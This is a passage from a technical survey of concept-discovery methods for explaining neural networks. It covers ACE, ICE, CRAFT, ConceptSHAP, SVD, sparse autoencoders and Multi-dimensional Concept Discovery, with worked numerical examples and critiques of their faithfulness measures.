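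Vielhaben and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against the share of pixels removed. They point out that an unhelpful explanation can still score best on this measure, because accuracy falls fastest when the whole object is treated as one concept. If the deleted segments are left as grey holes, the photograph is unlike the images the network was trained on, and the holes, rather than the missing concept, may cause some of its mistakes. Vielhaben and colleagues instead fill the holes with an algorithm that continues the surrounding image. They avoid the insertion test because it would require filling in almost an entire photograph convincingly, which is much harder.

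Kumar (2026) argues in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* that deletion-based approaches do not properly measure faithfulness. As a simple check, Kumar proposes that any faithfulness measure should give a lower rating to explanations made of random concepts. ACE's results are best read as showing that its top concepts cover parts of the image that matter to the network, but not how the network reasons.

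Ghorbani and colleagues also scattered segments from a class's most important concepts at random over an empty image. Inception-V3 still classified the image correctly for several classes. Basketball jerseys were enough for "basketball", and pieces of zebra skin were enough for "zebra", even without a whole animal in the image. With low-scoring concepts, accuracy stayed around chance. This shows more directly than the deletion test that some concepts are sufficient by themselves, and that the network can recognise these classes without their overall shape. The effect was strongest for classes with a distinctive pattern, such as the king snake, so it may not extend to classes that depend on how their parts fit together.

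### The cuts ignore the network

The main criticisms of ACE concern the segments. Vielhaben and colleagues object in their 2022 and 2023 papers that SLIC divides a photograph into segments without using the network. The activations affect which segments are grouped together, but not where their boundaries are. If a classifier recognises a wheel by the contrast between a dark tyre and a bright hub, SLIC may put the tyre and the hub in separate segments, and clustering cannot then recover the pattern.

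*Visual Concept Connectome* (Kowal, 2024) provides some evidence of this mismatch. Later layers of a convolutional network combine information from larger areas of the image. In ResNet50, the width of the area that can affect one feature vector grows from 43 pixels in the first group of layers to 435 in the last. ACE's segments hardly changed with the layer being explained. Their size relative to the image was 2.4 in the first group and 2.1 in the last, while for Kowal's own method, which produces separate segments for each layer, it rose from 4.2 to 47.9. Larger segments aren't necessarily more faithful, since a feature vector may depend on only a small part of the area that can affect it.

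### Resizing and grey filling

Enlarging the segments to fill a square input also distorts them. A segment that is three times as tall as it is wide gets stretched three times as much sideways as upwards. This distortion and the grey filling make the images unlike the network's training data, so a patch may produce different activations than it would inside a photograph. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) warn that the filling can bias the explanation. They use rectangular crops instead, which resemble the cropped images that modern networks see in training.

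The grey filling could also affect the CAVs. According to the code's instructions, the random sets consist of ordinary photographs, without grey areas or enlargement. A linear classifier can therefore separate a group of segments from these photographs partly by detecting that the segments are enlarged fragments. TCAV's significance test would not reliably catch this, because its random "concepts" are also ordinary photographs. The effect cannot fully explain the scores, since concepts from the same class often score very differently, such as 0.73 for the gallinule's grass and 0.46 for its body. Still, taking the random examples from segments of other classes would be a simple precaution.

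Whether the loss of scale is a fault depends on the task. Ghorbani and colleagues resize segments so that a near car window and a distant one count as the same concept. But in a network used to inspect machine parts, the size of a hole may be the only difference between a normal part and a defective one, and ACE removes that difference before the segment reaches the network.

### What ACE throws away

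ACE discards segments at several points, using thresholds that its designers chose by trial and error. With 25 groups of at most 40 segments, no more than 1,000 of the original 7,250 can appear in the final concepts. Less image content is lost than this suggests, because the three resolutions cover every photograph three times. But ACE can completely miss a rare concept, including one that someone auditing the network may be hoping to find. A feature that appears once in each of five photographs fails all three conditions for keeping a group, even if it determines the prediction whenever it is present.

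Fel and colleagues raise the same concern about discarded outliers. They add that each segment can belong to only one group, so a patch of striped fabric on a person's arm has to count as just one of stripes, fabric or arm. The user also has to choose a layer in advance, and concepts that are distinct in one layer may have merged in another.

Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledged some of these problems. They noted that resizing ignores a segment's shape, and that in theory ACE works best with classifiers that are robust to changes in scale and proportions, though they found it worked well in practice. They accepted that ACE can only find concepts made of groups of pixels, which excludes more abstract ones. They also wrote that the segmentation settings should ideally vary by class, because a city street may contain more concepts than a natural landscape, and they reported the duplicate and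 incoherent groups. Their discussion of limitations omits the grey filling and the information lost with discarded segments.

Zhang and colleagues consider that lost information a central weakness, because ACE offers no way to measure it. ACE can lose information by leaving segments unused, and also by grouping them, because a segment either belongs to a concept or doesn't, however far it is from the group's centre. Researchers can't rebuild the activations from the concepts to check whether the network would still make the same prediction. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced clustering with matrix factorisation, which approximately rebuilds the original activations from the concepts, so researchers can measure what is missing.

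## How do matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders find concepts?

Matrix factorisation describes each activation as a sum of a few shared directions.

### One problem, different constraints

Suppose a researcher collects n feature vectors from a layer with p channels and stacks them as the rows of a matrix A. A factorisation approximates A by the product of two smaller matrices:

A ≈ U Vᵀ

V is the dictionary, and each of its k columns is one concept direction. Each row of U holds the codes for one feature vector, the amounts of each concept to add. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that many discovery methods minimise the same quantity, the sum of squared differences between A and UVᵀ. They differ in which matrices U and V they allow:

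| Method | Constraint | What each feature vector becomes |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each row of U contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | The centre of one group |
| PCA | The columns of V are orthogonal and have length one | A sum that can add or subtract directions |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No entry of U or V is negative | A sum that can only add directions |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A small network computes U, and each row has few non-zero entries | A sum of a few directions from a large dictionary |

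Fel and colleagues list ACE under k-means, which describes only its clustering step.

A small example shows how much the constraint matters. Imagine four image patches of a dog and a layer with three channels, which respond to snouts, legs and fur:

| Patch | Snout | Leg | Fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Head | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. Body | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Close-up, mostly head | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4. Close-up, mostly body | 2 | 4 | 6 |

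If we ask for two concepts, k-means puts patches 1 and 2 in one group, with centre (1, 1, 2), and patches 3 and 4 in another, with centre (3, 3, 6). The second centre is three times the first, so the two concepts share a direction and differ only in strength. They separate "faint dog" from "vivid dog" but don't separate head from body.

Before they are scaled to length one, the directions PCA gives are (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0). The first represents the whole dog, and the second represents how much more head than body a patch contains. Adding the second to the first gives patch 1, and subtracting it from the first gives patch 2.

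NMF gives (1, 0, 1), which is snout with fur, and (0, 1, 1), which is leg with fur. These are the head and the body, and patch 3 is four units of head plus two of body. The angle between the two directions is 60 degrees. They couldn't be orthogonal, because directions without negative entries are orthogonal only if they share no active channel, and both of these must include fur.

PCA and NMF both rebuild this matrix perfectly, so deciding which directions count as concepts requires a criterion other than reconstruction error. The same problem occurs with real data. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares PCA with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions that are as statistically independent as possible. The paper reports that both methods explained the same share of the variance to within 0.001, because their directions span the same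 subspace.

NMF found the head and the body partly because patches 1 and 2 each show one of them alone. With only patches 3 and 4, two directions that each mix head with body, (4, 2, 6) and (2, 4, 6), would fit just as well. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

NMF also requires activations without negative values. Many image classifiers meet this condition because they use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For other networks, Barez and colleagues point to Semi-NMF, which allows negative entries in the dictionary but not in the codes.

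Fel and colleagues compared k-means, PCA and NMF on the last hidden layer of three image classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes. In ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. PCA was bound to do well, since it minimises this error by design. But PCA's directions changed most when they repeated the procedure on different subsets of the images, with an instability score of 0.38, compared with 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means. They concluded that NMF offers the best compromise. They also warn that PCA can overlook a concept that is equally present in every image, such as a dog's head in photographs of dogs, because it captures variation.

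### ICE has an orthogonal form and an oblique one

Zhang and colleagues developed Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE) to replace ACE's clustering. ICE factorises the feature vectors from all positions in photographs of one class into concept vectors and codes. The codes record how strongly each concept appears at each position, so they also serve as a heatmap. ICE then rebuilds the activations from the two, feeds them through the rest of the network and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

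Zhang and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations averaged over all positions. They can then calculate a concept's importance by multiplying each entry of its direction by the matching class weight and adding the products. If the weights for a dog class are (1, 0, 0.5), the head direction from the example has an importance of 1.5 and the body direction 0.5. Patch 3 contains four units of head and two of body, so it contributes 4 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 7 to the score. The original activations give the same result, 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 6 × 0.5 = 7.

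ICE can use k-means, PCA or NMF for the factorisation. Vielhaben and colleagues classify it as a D2 method when it uses PCA, which requires concepts to be orthogonal, and as a D3 method when it uses NMF, which allows them to be oblique. Zhang and colleagues found that PCA preserved the predictions best but that people understood NMF's concepts better, and they favoured NMF overall. Later comparisons that use PCA to represent ICE therefore test only its orthogonal form, not the NMF form its designers preferred.

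### CRAFT splits concepts and disturbs their codes

Concept Recursive Activation Factorization for Explainability (CRAFT) also uses NMF, but on rectangular crops instead of single positions. Fel and colleagues select the images that the network assigns to a class, including images it misclassifies. They average each crop's activations over all positions to get one feature vector per crop.

They adopted crops partly because they believed that ICE treats grass at the bottom of an image and grass at the top as different concepts. But ICE pools the feature vectors from all positions and discards their coordinates before factorising, so it would assign the two patches to separate concepts only if their activations differed for some other reason.

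CRAFT uses recursion to split concepts that have merged in late layers. To separate the classes, a classifier tends to draw the activations of each class together, which can blend concepts that were distinct in earlier layers. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops with the highest codes for it and factorises their activations in an earlier layer to produce sub-concepts. Fel and colleagues showed people a crop and asked whether it fitted better with a sub-concept or with the broader concept. Machine-learning experts and lay people both chose the sub-concept about three-quarters of the time.

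To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the codes by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records how the output changes. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if all the other codes stayed fixed, including variance from its interactions with other concepts. If the output is 3m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random multipliers for two concepts, the first concept contributes nine times as much variance as the second, so their Sobol indices are 0.9 and 0.1. TCAV would give both a score of 1, because increasing either concept always increases the output.

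Fel and colleagues tested this ranking by deleting concepts from the codes, which avoids leaving grey patches in the image. The output changed faster when they deleted concepts in order of Sobol index than in order of TCAV score. However, a 2023 analysis by Fel and colleagues proves that in the last hidden layer, several simpler measures, such as multiplying each code by its gradient, give the best possible order for deletion and insertion. The extra computation for Sobol indices is therefore mainly worthwhile in earlier layers.

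CRAFT can also trace a code back to the pixels that produced it. ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel", and an ordinary heatmap did not explain why. CRAFT identified two concepts behind the decision, one that looked like dirt and one that looked like ski trousers. Both are common in photographs of people shovelling.

The main test with people measured whether explanations helped them predict a classifier's decisions on new images. A utility score of 1 means that participants did no better than people who had trained without explanations:

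| Task | CRAFT | ACE | Best heatmap method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased classifier | 1.53 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Species of fossil leaf | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox, with complex errors | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

CRAFT clearly helped people spot the biased classifier, but it did only slightly better than heatmaps in the leaves task. In the fox task, none of the methods helped, and participants who saw CRAFT's concepts did worse than those without explanations.

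### Learning concepts from the predictions

A factorisation can rebuild the activations well but miss the features the network uses to make its decision. For example, grass may account for much of the activation in photographs of a St Bernard even if the network doesn't need it to recognise the dog. *FACE* (2025) addresses this by adding the classifier's predictions to the NMF objective. An earlier method, ConceptSHAP, goes further by not trying to match the activations at all.

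In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) start with a set of concept vectors, score how closely each part of an input lines up with each vector, and set low scores to zero. A small second network then turns the scores back into activations, which the original network uses to make its prediction. Training adjusts the vectors and the second network to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

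Their completeness score compares this accuracy with that of the original network:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

For example, Yeh and colleagues explained a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9, where chance is 0.5. Four concepts gave a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.89. (MCD uses "completeness" for a different quantity, which it calculates from the class weights.)

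A high score means the concept scores contain enough information to recover the prediction. It is weaker evidence that the network uses these concepts, because the additional network has 500 hidden units and may do part of the computation itself. For the film reviews, Yeh and colleagues also tested the concepts' effect directly by adding typical phrases for each concept to the reviews. Phrases for a concept with words such as "worst" and "awful" lowered the average predicted score from 0.52 to 0.10, while phrases for one with words such as "excellent" and "wonderful" raised it to 0.68.

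The training objective also rewards concepts whose closest examples resemble them, and it penalises similarity between concepts. The penalty encourages large angles between them but does not enforce right angles, so ConceptSHAP's concepts are oblique. In an experiment with 50 kinds of animal, Yeh and colleagues learned 70 concepts and had to remove 17 near-duplicates.

The method gets its name from Shapley values, which divide a joint result among its contributors. A concept's importance is the average increase in completeness from adding it, taken over every order in which the concepts could be added. Suppose concept A alone gives a completeness of 0.6, concept B alone 0.4, and both together 0.8. A adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its importance is 0.5. B's is 0.3, and the two add up to 0.8. The method can detect concepts that matter only in combination, which testing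 one direction at a time can miss.

Yeh and colleagues also generated images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, of which only five affected the labels. People identified all five from ConceptSHAP's examples, but an average of only 3.9 from PCA's, 3.8 from k-means's and 3.0 from ACE's. The comparison favours ConceptSHAP, because PCA and k-means don't use the predictions and so can't separate the five relevant shapes from the ten irrelevant ones. Still, it is good evidence that using the predictions helps when the aim is to explain decisions.

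### Starting orthogonal, then splitting

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds orthogonal directions much as PCA does, but usually without first subtracting the average activation. In the dog example, both give the same two directions. In *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*, Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) applied SVD to images from all ImageNet classes together. They assumed that concepts should be orthogonal so that they are as separable as possible.

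SVD orders its directions by how much the activations vary along them, which gives little information about any particular class. Graziani and colleagues therefore reorder them. For each direction, they multiply the activation by the gradient of the class output, average over the images of the class, and compare the result with the results for other classes. A direction ranks highly if its contribution to this class is unusually strong.

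The top direction for "police van" responded to tyres and police markings, but also to dogs' chests. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, added a step to separate such mixtures. The method clusters the images that activate a direction most strongly and uses the centre of each cluster as a new concept vector. For police vans, this gave one vector for the markings and another for dog fur. Another direction split into babies, teddy bears and necklaces.

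Graziani and colleagues accepted that the new vectors are no longer orthogonal so that each could have one meaning. Their final method therefore belongs to D3, although it starts from D2. Most SVD directions each formed a single cluster and did not need splitting, while single channels were much more likely to mix several patterns.

To test the concepts' importance, they covered the image regions where the top five concepts were strongest. Performance fell substantially for 962 of the 1,000 classes. In a second test, they left the images intact and set the weights most closely linked to each concept to zero. Removing five concepts this way reduced accuracy on unseen images from 0.76 to 0.68, while removing random weights reduced it to 0.73. The concepts therefore matter more than random weights, but by a smaller margin than the first test suggests.

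### More directions than dimensions

PCA and SVD can return at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions. They therefore can't return a separate direction for each feature if the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, such as five features as five directions in a plane. This is called superposition, and sparse autoencoders are meant to recover features stored this way.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia, a family of small language models. Their SAE computes the codes c from an activation x, and then rebuilds the activation:

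c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

The rows of M are the dictionary directions, each of length one, and b is a list of learned offsets. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the codes multiplied by α, which pushes most of the codes to zero. A larger α makes this push stronger.

The activations of the smallest Pythia model have 512 dimensions, so a dictionary twice that size has 1,024 directions. At most 512 of them can be mutually orthogonal, so some pairs must be non-orthogonal, whatever the training method.

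A dictionary with three directions in two dimensions shows how sparse codes work when directions overlap. The directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the offsets are zero. If the activation is (2, 0), the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1 along the three directions. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the resulting code (2, 0, 0) rebuilds the activation exactly.

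Now suppose the activation is (1.5, 0.87), the sum of two units of the first direction and one of the second. The encoder computes 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the code is (1.5, 0, 0). This code underestimates the first concept and misses the second. The method therefore works best when few concepts are active at a time.

The sparsity penalty also affects which concepts appear. In the dog example, head and body are enough to rebuild every patch. If each direction has length one, their codes for patch 3 are 5.66 and 2.83, which add up to 8.49. If the dictionary also contains a direction for the whole dog, (1, 1, 2), it can rebuild the patch from whole dog and head with codes of 4.90 and 2.83. These add up to 7.73, so the penalty favours the combined concept even though head and body fit the patch equally well.

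To measure how understandable their directions were, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe the text that activated each one. The model then used the description to predict the direction's activations on other text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual values. In the early layers, SAE directions scored far higher on average than single channels, random directions, PCA or ICA. By layer 4 they were level with ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. Scores also varied widely between individual SAE directions. One for words containing the letter W scored 0.55, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

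Another experiment tested whether the directions affect the model's output. Pythia had to complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is the other person mentioned earlier. Cunningham and colleagues changed the activations along selected directions so that the model would name someone else. They needed fewer SAE directions than PCA components for the same effect. SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that it came from sparsity and not just from the larger dictionary.

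The main weakness of SAEs is that their dictionaries are unstable. According to *Archetypal SAE* (2025), small changes to the training data can produce a substantially different dictionary, while older factorisation methods are more stable but rebuild the activations less well. The paper proposes restricting each direction to a weighted average of real activations. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each type of SAE has built-in assumptions about how concepts are arranged. For instance, TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest codes, suit concepts that differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions. An SAE may entirely miss concepts that don't fit its assumptions.

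### Concepts as cones

If many dictionaries fit equally well, human labels could help to choose between them. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts that people have labelled and then use these to predict the class. Both learn a set of directions and add them in non-negative amounts, so the points they can reach form a cone. In the dog example, the cone of "head" and "body" contains every mixture of the two but no point with a negative amount of either. On this account, supervised and unsupervised methods differ only in how they choose the cone.

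The account does not cover every factorisation. Rocchi and colleagues include PCA, but PCA needs negative codes. It can produce patch 2, the dog's body, only by subtracting its second direction from its first, so the patch lies outside PCA's cone. They also list ICE only as an orthogonal method and omit its NMF form.

If an SAE has found the concepts that people care about, its cone should contain the directions of the bottleneck model. Rocchi and colleagues call the degree to which it does so coverage. They also measure how well the SAE's codes predict the bottleneck model's concept values (R²), and how closely individual SAE concepts match labelled ones in direction and activity (alignment). As a check, they compared trained SAEs with random, untrained ones. These are the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet and on CUB, a set of bird photographs:

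| Measure | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random | CUB, trained | CUB, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| R² | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Alignment | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The random SAEs had much better coverage because random directions point all over the space and so produce a very wide cone. In the extreme case of the three directions 120 degrees apart, the cone is the entire plane, so it contains every concept. Coverage is the measure that follows most directly from the idea of cones, but it can't be used to distinguish a good dictionary from a meaningless one. The trained SAEs did score better on R² and alignment, but the gap was small on the bird photographs, where even a random SAE reached an R² of 0.85.

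Rocchi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reading all the measures together. They also accept that human labels are incomplete and biased, and agreement with those labels is evidence that a concept is plausible, not that it is faithful.

Within those limits, the measures are some guide to how large the dictionary should be. Larger dictionaries improved coverage and R² but slightly weakened the match with individual labelled concepts. Rocchi and colleagues found the best balance when the dictionary had about twice as many directions as the activations had dimensions.

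## How does MCD find concepts that span several dimensions?

Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD) looks for groups of feature vectors that share a subspace, so it can keep variants of a concept together. The factorisation methods and sparse autoencoders give each concept one direction, so they may list pickup wheels and trailer-truck wheels as separate entries, with no record that both are wheels. Vielhaben and colleagues introduced the clustering procedure in 2022 under the name SSCCD. In their 2023 paper on MCD, they kept the clustering and added a way to divide a class score exactly among the concepts.

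### Rebuilding each point from the others

The clustering step is a form of sparse subspace clustering (SSC). *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2012) used SSC to separate moving objects in videos and to sort photographs of faces by person. SSC relies on the fact that two points on a plane through zero are enough to rebuild any other point on it, if the two form a basis. Rebuilding that point from points outside the plane usually takes more of them. So if we rebuild each point from as few others as possible, we should mostly pick points from its own subspace, even if they are far away.

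Here are five points in a layer with three channels. Three lie on the floor of the room, and two lie on a line that rises from the corner at 53 degrees to the floor:

| Point | Activations | Subspace |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | (1, 0, 0) | Floor |
| P2 | (0, 1, 0) | Floor |
| P3 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | Floor |
| L1 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | Line |
| L2 | (0, 0.75, 1) | Line |

P2 is 0.89 away from L1, but 1.41 from P1 and 1.90 from P3. The best two-group k-means solution puts P2 with the line points and leaves P1 and P3 together. SSC rebuilds P2 as 0.75 × P1 − 1.25 × P3, regardless of these distances. It uses no line points, because they would add height that no floor point can cancel. Similarly, it rebuilds L1 as 0.8 × L2, without any floor points.

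Searching for the smallest set of points takes too long for large datasets. Elhamifar and Vidal instead minimise the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which also tends to leave most of them at zero.

Real activations are noisy, so they rarely lie exactly on a subspace. MCD therefore uses a version of SSC based on the elastic net, for which You, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Oracle Based Active Set Algorithm for Scalable Elastic Net Subspace Clustering*, developed a fast algorithm. For each feature vector φ, it chooses the coefficients r that minimise

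λ‖r‖₁ + ((1 − λ)/2)‖r‖₂² + (γ/2)‖φ − Φr‖₂²

Here Φ contains all the other feature vectors. The first term is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, the second is based on the sum of their squares, and the third penalises reconstruction error. A larger γ forces a closer fit, and λ, which lies between 0 and 1, balances the first two terms.

The squared term is needed because the first term alone can link each vector to so few others that a single subspace splits into several groups. Suppose two vectors are identical and either could supply a coefficient of 1. Splitting the coefficient equally between them leaves the sum of absolute values at 1 but reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5. The second term therefore creates more links, but if it has too much weight, some of them will join different subspaces. On 7,200 photographs of 100 objects, You and colleagues grouped 69 per cent correctly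 with a tuned balance between the two terms, compared with 57 per cent for the original SSC.

Vielhaben and colleagues set γ to 10 and found that values between 5 and 50 made little difference. The 2022 settings also include an elastic net parameter τ of 1.0. If τ is the same quantity as λ, the experiments used the plain sparse penalty, without the squared terms.

### From coefficients to subspaces

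Rebuilding a vector that fits no subspace tends to take many other vectors or large coefficients. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore treat the vectors with the largest coefficient sums as outliers. They remove those above the 75th percentile and recompute the coefficients for the rest. This cut-off is a rule of thumb, like those they criticise ACE for using to discard segments. It does less harm in MCD, though, because MCD later applies the concepts to every position in a new photograph, and anything they don't cover shows up as a remainder.

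The coefficients form a matrix R, with one column per feature vector. MCD turns it into an affinity matrix, which records how strongly each pair of vectors is linked:

W = |R| + |Rᵀ|

The absolute values are needed because a negative coefficient indicates a shared subspace just as well as a positive one. Adding the transpose makes each link symmetric, even if only one of the two vectors was used to rebuild the other. In the example, P1 has a coefficient of 0.75 in rebuilding P2, and P2 has one of 1.33 in rebuilding P1, so their link has strength 2.08, while every link between the floor and the line is zero.

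Spectral clustering then divides this network of links into groups. It computes a matrix called the graph Laplacian from W and uses some of its eigenvectors to give every point new coordinates. Strongly linked points get similar coordinates. In the example, the three floor points share one set of coordinates and the two line points share another. Ordinary k-means then groups the points by these coordinates, which works because the distances between them reflect links rather than positions in activation space.

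Elhamifar and Vidal proved when the links stay within subspaces. The condition depends on how the subspaces are arranged:

- Subspaces are *independent* if none of them shares a direction with the combined span of the others. For noise-free points, the links are then always correct, however small the angles between the subspaces.
- Subspaces are *disjoint* if no two of them share a direction, which is a weaker requirement. The links are then correct if the smallest principal angle, the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in another, is large enough for the way the points are spread.

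These results support using SSC for oblique concepts, but they don't directly cover noisy activations. Closely related concepts, such as a dog's head and body, are probably the hardest to separate.

Finally, MCD applies PCA to each cluster and keeps the leading components as the basis of that concept. Fukunaga and Olsen's 1971 heuristic estimates how many to keep, so different concepts can have different numbers of dimensions. Implementers should check whether their PCA software subtracts the average first, because a subspace has to pass through zero and subtracting the average can remove the direction from zero to the centre of the cluster.

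### Splitting a feature vector into concepts

The concepts rarely span the whole activation space, so MCD adds one more subspace, the orthogonal complement, which contains every direction at right angles to all of them. It can then write any feature vector as the sum of one part per concept and one part in the complement.

For example, suppose a layer has four channels and two concepts. C1 is the plane spanned by the first two axes, and C2 is the line along (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0). Together they span the first three axes, so the complement is the fourth axis. We want to split the feature vector (1, 2, 0.8, 0.5).

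Only C2 contributes to the third channel, so the 0.8 there must come from exactly one unit of C2, which is (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0). The complement contributes (0, 0, 0, 0.5), and C1 contributes the remaining (1, 1.4, 0, 0).

C1 and C2 are oblique, so we have to solve for all the parts together. Projecting the vector onto each concept separately would assign the full 2 in the second channel to C1, and 1.84 units instead of 1 to C2. Part of the vector would then be counted twice.

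The split is unique only if the subspaces are independent. Vielhaben and colleagues state a weaker condition, that the concepts are pairwise disjoint, and report that their experiments never violated it. *Exact Subspace Segmentation and Outlier Detection by Low-Rank Representation* (2011) explains that the two conditions are equivalent for two subspaces but not for three or more. For example, three lines in a plane, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), are pairwise disjoint because no two share a direction. But the point (1, 1) can be written as either one unit of the third concept or one unit each of the first two, so an explanation could credit either.

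SSC can sometimes cluster such data correctly, so correct clusters don't guarantee a unique split. According to *Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2013), SSC was one of only two methods with a proof for disjoint subspaces.

The problem probably didn't affect the main MCD experiments. They used about five concepts per class, averaging 44 dimensions each, in a layer with 2,048 dimensions, so the concepts had plenty of room to be independent. The problem becomes unavoidable if the concepts' dimensions add up to more than the layer has.

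Even a unique split can be unstable if two concepts are almost parallel. Suppose one lies along (1, 0) and the other along (0.995, 0.1), less than six degrees away. The vector (0, 1) is then 10 times the second minus 9.95 times the first. If the class weights are (1, 1), the concepts contribute 10.95 and −9.95 to a score of 1. These contributions are correct, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the decision depended on two powerful, opposing concepts.

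### Activation maps and relevance maps

A concept activation map shows where in a photograph a concept is present. At each position, MCD computes the length of the concept's part of the feature vector. In the four-channel example, the lengths are 1.72 for C1, 1 for C2 and 0.5 for the complement. MCD enlarges the grid of lengths to the size of the photograph and overlays it. People can use the test photographs with the highest values as typical examples to name the concept.

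SSCCD used the angle between the feature vector and the subspace instead, so a faint wheel and a vivid one could count equally. Vielhaben and colleagues tried this on a ResNet50 that they had trained to recognise attributes of celebrities' faces. They found concepts for the chin, nose and hairline in photographs labelled male and applied them to photographs labelled female. They scaled the angles so that values below 1 meant a concept was present:

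| Concept found in male faces | Average for male faces | Average for female faces |
|---|---|---|
| Chin | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Nose | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Hairline | 0.98 | 1.01 |

On average, only the chin concept still counted as present in female faces. Vielhaben and colleagues inferred that the network distinguishes male noses from female ones, which a heatmap would not reveal. The differences are small and close to the threshold, so the evidence is only suggestive.

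A relevance map shows how much a concept contributes to the class score. Like ICE, MCD uses a layer where this score is a weighted sum of the averaged activations, plus a constant called the bias. The class weights form a vector w, and a concept's contribution is the same weighted sum for its part of the averaged feature vector. If the vector from the example is such an average and the class weights are (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5), the contributions are:

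| Part | Activations | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | (1, 1.4, 0, 0) | 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9 |
| C2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| Complement | (0, 0, 0, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| Whole vector | (1, 2, 0.8, 0.5) | 3.15 |

The contributions add up to the logit before the bias. Vielhaben and colleagues call this equality the completeness relation.

The same calculation works at each position. Suppose the photograph has two positions, with feature vectors (2, 2.8, 0, 1) and (0, 1.2, 1.6, 0), whose average is the vector above. C1 contributes 3.8 at the first position and C2 contributes 2 at the second, and neither contributes anything at the other position. Averaging over both positions again gives 1.9 for C1 and 1.0 for C2. The relevance maps therefore divide an ordinary heatmap of the class score into one map per concept.

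The two kinds of map can disagree, because a concept may be clearly visible without affecting the decision, or may lower the score for the class. Across the test photographs, the correlation between activation and positive relevance was 0.45. In one photograph of a police van, Vielhaben and colleagues found five concepts that roughly matched windows with livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The first two contributed most of the score. The complement, which was mainly background, was slightly active but was the only part that lowered the score.

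SSCCD, which had no completeness relation, turned each concept into a mask over the photograph and used an existing heatmap method to measure the relevance of the masked region. Integrated Gradients and PredDiff, two such methods, ranked the concepts in nearly the same order, with median rank correlations of at least 0.9 over 42 classes. The ranking was therefore fairly robust, but the relevance scores depended on the heatmap method, whereas MCD derives them directly from the network's weights.

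### The completeness score

MCD also measures how much of a class's weight vector the concepts cover. It splits w in the same way as a feature vector and compares the part in the complement, w⊥, with the whole:

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

In the example, w⊥ is (0, 0, 0, 0.5). Its squared length is 0.25 and that of w is 1.75, so η = 1 − 0.25/1.75 ≈ 0.86.

This score, η, depends only on the class weights and the concepts, so it is the same for every photograph. It can differ from the share of a photograph's logit that the concepts explain, which in the example is 2.9 of 3.15, or 92 per cent. The difference can be much larger, because η does not measure how active each direction is. If the fourth channel were zero in every photograph, C1 and C2 would explain every logit completely, but η would still be 0.86.

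MCD measures a concept's importance to a class by the length of that concept's part of w. These parts are (0.5, 0.625, 0, 0) for C1 and (0, 0.375, 0.5, 0) for C2. Their squared lengths are 0.64 and 0.39, which add up to 1.28 with the complement's 0.25, while the squared length of w is 1.75. The missing 0.47 comes from the overlap between the two oblique concepts. Squared lengths add up to the whole only when the concepts are orthogonal. MCD's concepts usually aren't, so these importances are a guide rather than an exact division.

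### What completeness does not guarantee

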